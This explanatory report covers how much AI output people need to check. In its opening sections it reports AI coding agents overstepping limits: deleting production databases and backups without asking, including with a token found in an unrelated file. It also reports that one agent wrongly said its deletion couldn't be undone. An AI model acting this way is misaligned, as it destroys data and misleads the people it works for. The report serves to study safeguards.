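The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that restores an earlier version of a project, including its database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company's fixes included separate databases and a safer rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

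### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's account and the reports based on it give this sequence:

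1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match (AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026)).
2. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete live data, according to a post on Bubbles.
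4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model. That seems fair, though PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could find it.

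### What would have prevented the deletions

| Protection | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | No, because the agent ran a command and didn't submit code for review | No, for the same reason |
| Limiting permissions | Yes, if the agent could reach only a test database | Yes, if the token worked only for web domains |
| Keeping separate backups | No, but a backup would have protected the data if the rollback had failed | No, but a recent copy elsewhere would have shortened the outage and saved most of the data |

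If the software required approval, a person could have stopped either deletion by rejecting the command, but only if they noticed what it would do. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, so a hurried reviewer might have assumed the volume belonged to staging and approved the command. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the command even if the reviewer had approved it.

Companies needed these precautions before AI agents existed. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab deleted the company's live database while trying to clear a different server, and several of the company's backup methods turned out not to work. The two deletions by agents show that a company could review every line of its code and still lose its data to an agent with access to it. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents make such mistakes, or whether they make them more often than people.

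### Which changes can ship on automated checks

Documentation is a good candidate for release after automated checks, as in Anthropic's example for Claude Ship, because an unclear sentence does little harm before someone corrects it. A page of commands for readers to copy is an exception, since a wrong command could delete their files.

Prototypes are safer still, as long as they contain no real data and can't reach a live system. Many of the maintainers' objections in METR's study would matter little for code that its owner plans to throw away. Lemkin's project was also an experiment, but it held real records, so he needed the same protections as for a live product.

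New features can ship this way if the team can switch them off and they make no permanent changes. A new page layout qualifies. He and colleagues' flat revert rate is most relevant to changes like this, where users complain quickly and an engineer can undo the change. A layout that also rewrote customers' saved settings would need more care, because switching it off wouldn't restore them.

Access-control code needs human review even if it passes every test. People who can open too many files may never report it, though they would complain if they were locked out, so the error can last for years without causing a revert or an incident. StrongDM's unreviewed software is access-control software. The reviewer is most useful for deciding who should be refused access and making sure the automated tests cover those cases.

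Payments are different because errors are found quickly but are expensive to reverse. Suppose a shop takes 20,000 payments a day and a faulty change charges 1% of them twice. If the shop notices after three days, an engineer may be able to undo the change in a minute, but the shop still owes 600 refunds. In a count of reverts, this would add one, the same as undoing a change that misplaced a button.

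Data migrations, which move or restructure stored information, can destroy the only copy of what they change. If a migration rounds every stored price to the nearest dollar, reverting the code won't bring back the cents. A team can rehearse the migration on a copy and have software compare the records before and after, but before the real run, someone should read exactly what it will delete or overwrite. They should also confirm that a recent backup is stored elsewhere, that the agent can't delete it, and that someone has successfully restored data from it.

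## Choosing which outputs a person should check

Selective review means sending only some outputs to a person. For example, a team might read every data migration but let documentation merge once it passes automated checks. A team can choose which outputs to review by the risk of the task, by the system's confidence in each answer, or at random.

### Risk, confidence and random sampling

Choosing by risk means deciding in advance which kinds of output a person will always check. This doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it works best when most errors fall into kinds that someone can name. Most errors fell into such kinds in a test reported in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, it decided whether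 the patient had begun a new line of therapy, which researchers need to know when they select patients for a study.

The model disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 decisions. Switches to a different class of drug made up 488 of the decisions but only three of the errors. A team that left those switches unchecked would skip 63% of the decisions and accept an error rate of 0.6% on them, compared with 18% on the other 292. Such a rule is easy to pick after seeing the errors, so a team would have to confirm it on new patients.

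The break-even rule also considers the severity of an error and the cost of a check, so the outputs most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also considers whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. In its benchmark, however, ranking outputs by all these factors and ranking them by risk alone left people exposed to almost the same number of wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs.

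Software can choose outputs by confidence, sending a person every answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. This can pick out a doubtful answer within a kind of task that is usually safe, but it misses errors that the model makes confidently. Random sampling is the least efficient way to find errors, because checking 20% of outputs finds only about 20% of the errors. But it includes outputs that a risk rule or a confidence score would let through unchecked, so it can show which errors those methods miss.

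### A worked example

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that 200 outputs are flagged for human review, including 35 of the wrong ones. The other 15 errors are among the 800 outputs released without review, an error rate of 1.9%. If reviewers fix 80% of the flagged errors, they fix 28 and miss seven, so 22 of the original 50 errors remain.

| Policy | Outputs checked | Errors fixed | Errors left |
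|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Check 200 at random | 200 | 8 | 42 |
| Check the 200 flagged outputs | 200 | 28 | 22 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

Checking all 1,000 outputs fixes 12 more errors than checking only the 200 flagged ones, but takes five times the work. At $5 per check, each error fixed costs about $36 among the flagged outputs and about $333 among the other 800. Checking only the flagged outputs is therefore the cheapest policy if an uncaught error costs between $36 and $333. Above $333, checking everything is cheapest.

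That comparison assumes that reviewers never introduce an error into a correct output. A reviewer who checks everything has many more chances to do so, because the full set contains 950 correct outputs and the flagged batch contains only 165. If reviewers introduce errors into more than about 1.5% of the correct outputs they see, checking everything leaves more errors than checking only the flagged outputs. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave a wrong final answer in about 10% of the cases where the model was right.

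The team can't see the 15 errors it released, so it needs a random audit to estimate how many there are. A sample of 100 of the 800 unflagged outputs would contain about two errors on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. One clean sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that the flag works, and the team would have to keep sampling.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting limits on errors and on reviewers' workload before choosing the threshold. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system isn't ready to run unsupervised, and the team shouldn't loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The advice is sensible, but the paper is theoretical and includes no trial with reviewers.

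### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which answers to check. If a model instead states 70% confidence in every right answer and 60% in every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a person could find all its errors by checking only the answers below 65%.

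Discrimination therefore matters more for deciding which outputs to check first, while calibration matters for deciding when to stop checking, because a team needs realistic probabilities to estimate how many errors remain. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. A team can use examples with known answers to find out how often the model is right at each score, and relabel the scores to match. Relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

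The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The flag in the worked example would need an AUROC of about 0.85, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, the 200 outputs sent to people would include about 31 of the 50 errors if the flag's AUROC were 0.81, and only about 18 if it were 0.65.

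### How well models' confidence works

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.81. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, while the small model Gemma 3 1B was no better than chance. Confidence was most useful on applied and professional questions, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and least useful on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66.

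These figures may not carry over to other work. Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and a model's rank on one test had no relation to its rank on the other. A company therefore has to measure discrimination on its own task, with the same wording it will use to ask for confidence. An upgrade may not help either, since Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents rank their own results no better than older ones on GAIA.

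Another test, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.103 and was underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, a worse score than if it had given 50% every time.

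Newer models can be confidently wrong too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies attached confidence scores to 167 wrong answers, and 120 of those scores (72%) were at least 80 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a score of at least 90. Based on the published counts, sending a person every answer scored below 90 would have caught only about four of that model's 26 errors in the harder condition, where the evidence was buried.

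Confidence scores can help a person choose which outputs to check even when the scores are inaccurate as probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were miscalibrated but had an AUROC of 0.71. Because the model picked the problems, the test doesn't show how well it would rank problems chosen by someone else.

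Asking the same question repeatedly is another way to estimate confidence. In *Confidently Wrong*, Richard Wang (2026) had three small models answer questions about company accounts, then repeated each question eight times. When all eight repeats agreed with an answer, it was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 30% of the questions, and on nearly two-thirds of those the repeats all gave the same wrong answer. Having a person check every question where the answers differed would therefore have caught only about 37% of its errors.

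He also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. If people checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe picked, they would see 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if Qwen judged its own answers and 20% if the answers were picked at random. Even a perfect selection would include only 66% of the errors, because more than 20% of the answers were wrong. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It was also less accurate when he trained it on one set of financial questions and used it on another, and he didn't test it on large models.

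### Learning from earlier corrections

Reviewers' past corrections can be a better guide than the model's confidence. GPT-5-mini gave 96% of its decisions in the myeloma test a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, so the scores did little to separate easy cases from hard ones. Oni and colleagues instead grouped similar drug changes and counted how often clinicians had overturned the model's answer in each group. If clinicians have checked n answers in a group and overturned e of them, the estimated chance that the next answer is wrong is

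(e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If π is 0.3 and clinicians have overturned two of ten answers, the estimate is 3.2 / 14, or 23%. As they check more answers, it moves towards the rate they actually observe.

The researchers then measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of all patients had an uncorrected error.

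| How the team chose patients | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By earlier corrections | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

A real team wouldn't know when it had reached 5%. If it relied on the method's own estimate, it would typically stop after reviewing 56% of patients, when the true figure was about 2%. This is safer than stopping at 5%, but it means reviewing more patients than necessary. The study was also a simulation that treated every clinician's decision as correct, so it didn't test how reviewers' mistakes would affect the results. The method feeds corrections back to the model as examples, so one wrong correction could distort both the model's output and the estimate.

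A low average error rate can also hide a group of outputs that are often wrong. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models that search for corporate events to fill gaps in a database, and used a risk score to accept some records automatically. The threshold for acceptance was set to meet a 5% error target. Gemini 3.6 Flash had 73% of its records accepted, with an error rate of 3.7%, while GPT-5.6 Luna missed the target at 6.8%. The low averages came mostly from records with no event to report. Among accepted records that did have an event, 44% to 71% were wrong, depending on the model. A team could reasonably accept the "no event" records automatically and have a person check the rest.

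### Why a second model may share the first one's mistakes

A team could also ask a second model to check the first one's work, but both models may have learned the same misconception from similar training text or may misread the same ambiguous sentence. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Correlations were stronger between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

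Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. With shared errors 7.7 times as common, it would catch only about 38%.

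The correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. For n judges, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

These three judges are therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding weaker models made the panel more varied but didn't improve its decisions. A panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. The study measured choices between two answers, so it doesn't show how often the models would miss the same fault in a long report.

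*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the human raters who supplied the reference scores sometimes disagreed with each other.

A second model can still help find errors. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. Song worked alone and couldn't fully verify the records of the Claude reviews. Even if the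 figures are right, the best of these pairs missed more than 40% of the errors.

A model's verdict may be more useful for deciding what a person reads first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found that 42.5% of the entries they checked in FOLIO, a dataset that translates English into formal logic, were wrong. They had Gemma 4 31B judge each entry and suggest a correction where needed, then simulated a person who read the doubtful entries first. The person had to read about 20% of the entries to bring the dataset to 90% accuracy, but would have had to read 76% of them if they had read the original entries in random order.

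Choosing the right entries to check can't explain all of that gain. Raising accuracy from 57.5% to 90% means correcting at least 32.5% of the entries, so Gemma's own corrections must have contributed. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes. The researchers advise testing the method on a small set of known answers before using it with a new dataset or model.

### Models reviewing manuscripts with known errors

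*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) shows how badly a model can perform as a reviewer. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Each error contradicted something else in the manuscript. For example, an abstract might give a program's speedup as 2.5 times when the results still gave 2.25. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts.

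The two models found 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had inserted when he asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when he also told them to cross-check the claims. With the ordinary request, neither model found any case where he had reversed a trend, such as changing "accuracy improves" to "accuracy degrades". Giving the models the figures as well as the text made them find fewer errors. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't received.

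An editor also couldn't have used the models' scores to decide which manuscripts needed a closer look. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models, which read only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

Both models were well behind the strongest available by August 2026, so these rates shouldn't be applied to newer models. Alharbi also used Pixtral both to propose the errors and to judge whether each review had found them, although he rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92%. He didn't have people look for the same errors, so the audit doesn't measure how many a human reviewer would have caught.

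### Combining fixed rules with a model

Ordinary software can prevent some errors, so neither a person nor a second model needs to check for them. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turns industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. When a model wrote the whole summary, every file was in a valid format, but none contained all the required information.

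The engineers checked whether the log already contained the value of each field in the summary. It contained more than half of them, including times and severity levels, so software now copies those directly. The model handles only questions of judgment, such as whether a problem is still active. If it returns a severity level that differs from the log's, the software keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.

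After several fixes, all 15 test summaries were complete. But the logs were synthetic, and the engineers had found the faults using the same logs, so this result doesn't come from an independent test. A complete summary can also contain a wrong judgment, and nobody compared the model's judgments with an expert's.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of work in a Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 documents each. GPT-4o extracted details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total, and software compared them with the application form. The software marked matches as needing no verification and sent mismatches to a person.

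The researchers examined about 7,000 of these field checks from 200 applications and concluded that 76% needed no human intervention. That 76% includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. Someone has to read a result to notice even an obvious error, so the office could not safely leave all of these results unread. The results were accurate in 88% of the checks, and the researchers describe most of the errors as minor.

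The 76% is also a share of field checks, not of applications. An average application had about 35 field checks, so a person still had to review about eight. This may help explain why reviewers' productivity rose by only 20%. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The trial didn't measure how often reviewers accepted a wrong result marked as needing no verification.

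Results from the same team's tool for summarising companies' grant applications give a reason to worry about this. Before reviewers had the tool, the similarity between their summaries and GPT-4o's was 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. With the tool, it was 0.99, though that figure comes from only 11 applications. The researchers present the increase as better standardisation, but it would also happen if reviewers accepted the model's summaries almost unchanged.

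HAIMEDA, a system for writing reports on damaged medical devices, keeps a person responsible for the whole document. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built it with a German expert witness whose reports carry legal weight. Before the model writes anything, fixed rules check that the required information is present. After it writes the report, software compares the dates, numbers and identifiers with those in the source material. The software treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, but flags a serial number with one wrong character. Ordinary sentences can't be matched exactly, so it measures how similar their meaning is to the source.

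In tests with deliberate errors, the system detected all missing inputs, 83% of false dates, numbers and identifiers, 72% of false statements, and 65% of statements left out of the report. The rules can miss a false date or number because they can only compare those they detect in the text. The expert must therefore review any discrepancies and sign the report before anyone uses it.

With HAIMEDA, the expert spent half as long writing and a third less time on research, but twice as long on the final review. He saved 30% of his time overall. The comparison covers only three reports with the system and three without, all by the same person. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't test what each part of the system contributed, or whether the expert accepted wrong statements because the software hadn't flagged them.

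## What happened when output was released without review

An expert signs every HAIMEDA report, but companies release far more model output without anyone checking each item first, including chat replies, search summaries, encyclopedia articles, translations, customer-service messages, songs, podcasts and some software. Chat assistants are the largest case, and their users have been reading unreviewed answers since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022.

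### Chat assistants

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. About 24% of the messages asked for information. If only 1% of the replies to these were wrong, ChatGPT would have given about 43 million wrong answers a week. Human review was never practical at this scale, since spending 30 seconds on each message would take 3.75 million people working full time.

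ChatGPT's users do most of the checking, although automated filters block some harmful requests and a notice warns that it can make mistakes. Users check well when they can judge the answer by reading it. For example, someone who asks for a politer version of an email can see whether the new one is polite and still makes the same point. But users usually can't tell whether an answer about an unfamiliar drug is right, and most don't click through to the sources.

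In August 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors couldn't see his conversation, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told him. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The earlier broadcasters' and election tests don't give an error rate for ordinary use either, because the testers chose the questions.

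### Summaries in web search

Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. The start-up Oumi ran the latest independent test of their accuracy for the *New York Times*, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, according to razomua.media's *Google Answers Correctly 9 Out of 10 Times*. Developments Today's *Good enough in the lab, risky at internet scale* reports that accuracy was about 85% when Google's top model was Gemini 2.5 and 91% after the update to Gemini 3.

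As the answers became more accurate, a user who clicked every link could confirm fewer of them. Oumi called a correct answer "ungrounded" if the linked pages didn't fully support it. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* puts the ungrounded share of correct answers at 37% under the older model, and The Star puts it at more than half under Gemini 3. So about 54% of all answers were correct and fully supported under the older model (0.85 × 0.63), compared with less than 46% under Gemini 3.

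Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors. OpenAI, which made the test, estimated that about 3% of its questions have a wrong or disputed answer, so up to a third of the remaining 9% may not be Google's fault. OpenAI also chose questions that its earlier models often got wrong. Ordinary searches may be much easier, so TechRepublic's headline figure of 600 million inaccurate answers a day is doubtful. The computer scientist David Bader points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that Google disputed the result without publishing independently verified figures of its own.

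Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes tests of AI Overviews and the chatbot-like AI Mode on children's accounts between May and July 2026. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), both features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions. Parents and schools couldn't turn either one off.

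Google has withdrawn AI Overviews for some searches after embarrassing failures. It did this in May 2024, after one recommended putting glue on pizza, and again in January 2026, after the *Guardian* reported misleading advice about liver tests. Both times, the problem came to light only after the public had seen the answers.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts on an iPhone into a line or two. The feature reached Britain in December 2024. Within days, a summary of BBC alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another turned a *New York Times* alert about an arrest warrant into "Netanyahu arrested". In January, a summary described Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship hours before he played and won the final.

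These errors appeared under the news organisations' names, although no journalist had seen them. After the BBC complained, Apple first promised clearer labels. On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for others, such as messaging. This was sensible because someone who gets a garbled summary of a friend's message will probably open the message, whereas many people read a news alert and never open the article.

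Apple brought the news summaries back later that year as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. It added no human review. There is no published error rate for these summaries, and the examples come from people who noticed a mistake and took a screenshot.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes or adapts the articles, and xAI labeled them as fact-checked by Grok. Readers can't edit the text as they can on Wikipedia, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. If Grok consistently gets a fact wrong, the error can therefore remain after both the fact-check and a reader's complaint.

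In *What Did Elon Change?* (2025), Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared almost all of Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. More than half carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. The others were about three times as likely as Wikipedia's articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times.

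Those two counts are tiny for an encyclopedia of this size, and an article about Stormfront might reasonably cite the site. Musk also considers Wikipedia's editors biased, so he would reject their list as a standard. The study didn't check whether the articles were true, but it does show that an automated editor let through sources that human editors had agreed to exclude.

Errors in an encyclopedia can also spread to chatbots that cite it. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to just over a dozen questions. Readers of the answers that cited it were relying on one model's summary of an article written by another, with no human review of either.

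### Machine translation

People used machine translation without review long before ChatGPT. By 2016, Google Translate was handling more than 100 billion words a day. Specialists distinguish between translation for assimilation, in which a reader wants the gist of a foreign text, and translation for dissemination, in which somebody publishes the result. A reader who wants the gist knows a machine translated the text, can tolerate clumsy sentences, and can pay for a human translation if the text turns out to matter. Readers of a published translation reasonably assume it is accurate, so publishers have usually paid a translator to correct the machine's draft, a practice called post-editing.

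How the output will be used matters more than how well it reads. In a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues, native speakers judged 400 Google Translate translations of emergency department discharge instructions. Of these, 82.5% kept the overall meaning, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation told the patient to take an anti-tank missile for pain instead of ibuprofen. That error is too absurd to do much harm, but a patient might well follow a wrong dose. Google has changed its system since, so these rates are old, but the large gap between languages is still a reason to test each one separately.

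Publishing machine translations without review worked badly on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written most of the site's roughly 1,500 articles, often by pasting in machine translations full of elementary mistakes. Errors could stay up for years because so few Greenlandic speakers read the site. The site's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, deleted nearly all of the articles and eventually asked for the site to be closed.

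Amazon launched Kindle Translate as a free trial in November 2025. It lets authors who publish through Amazon release translations of their books without human editing. At first it covered translation between English and Spanish, and from German into English. Amazon says it automatically evaluates every translation for accuracy before publication, but it didn't explain how or give an error rate. Authors can preview the translation, which helps little if they can't read the language. Readers see a "Kindle Translate" label and can try a sample.

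A novel of 100,000 words has perhaps 7,000 sentences. If a translation reversed the meaning of one sentence in 1,000, the book would contain about seven such errors, and a short sample would probably contain none. But for most of these books the alternative is no translation at all, since Amazon says fewer than 5% of its titles are available in more than one language. Selling an unedited translation of a romance novel seems reasonable if it is clearly labeled, but an error in an unedited guide to foraging for mushrooms could poison someone.

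### Customer service

The best-known legal decision on an unreviewed chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

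In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers needn't check one part of it against another. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot predates ChatGPT and probably wasn't an LLM, but the same reasoning would apply to one. Such a ruling adds the customer's loss to the company's own L, at least when the customer is willing to sue over a few hundred dollars.

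A language model caused a similar problem at the coding tool company Cursor in April 2025. A fault was logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them emailed customer support, and an AI system called "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed each subscription on only one device, a policy that didn't exist. Other users read about it on Reddit and said they were cancelling. A co-founder apologised within days, refunded the user who had complained, and said that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails. Cursor could easily correct the false statement because it knew its own policy, but the bot had a human name, so customers had no reason to doubt what it said.

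Most replies in large deployments attract no such attention. The payments company Klarna said its assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, while people handled the rest. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025, however, its chief executive said the drive to cut costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 full-time staff by late 2025.

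Resolution rates can be misleading. In early 2025 the software company Salesforce reported that its own support agent had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% and passed 2% to a person. That leaves 14%, or about 53,000 conversations, that the agent neither resolved nor handed over. A conversation can also count as resolved when the answer was wrong. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. By that definition, Air Canada's chatbot would have resolved Moffatt's question, because he believed the answer and left. A company needs someone to read a random sample of resolved conversations to find errors like this.

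### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's trial with the health company Doctronic is the most informative case, because the state set conditions in advance for removing the human reviewer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 12 months, a period that can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

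The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it can send the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, with a notice that an AI system produced it. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Doubtful cases go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

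#### Eligible drugs

The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, injections and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that such programmes tend to expand (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

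The list includes melatonin and vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm in some patients with heart disease. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

#### From full review to sampling

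The agreement reduces checking in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Later accounts differ from this. Becker's Hospital Review says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is an average of 1.3 per drug, so doctors could finish phase one without seeing a renewal of flecainide. The agreement's list has at least nine classes, so checking 250 prescriptions per class would require at least 2,250 checks and give much better evidence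 about the blood thinners.

The sampling in phase three can miss a serious problem for some time. If the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are wrong, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Even if the sample contains one, the patient may already have been taking the drug for weeks.

#### Results in 2026

Fierce Healthcare reports that the trial was still in phase one after seven months, with doctors checking the renewals. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The published five-month results therefore show how well the software agreed with its reviewers, but not what happens without them.

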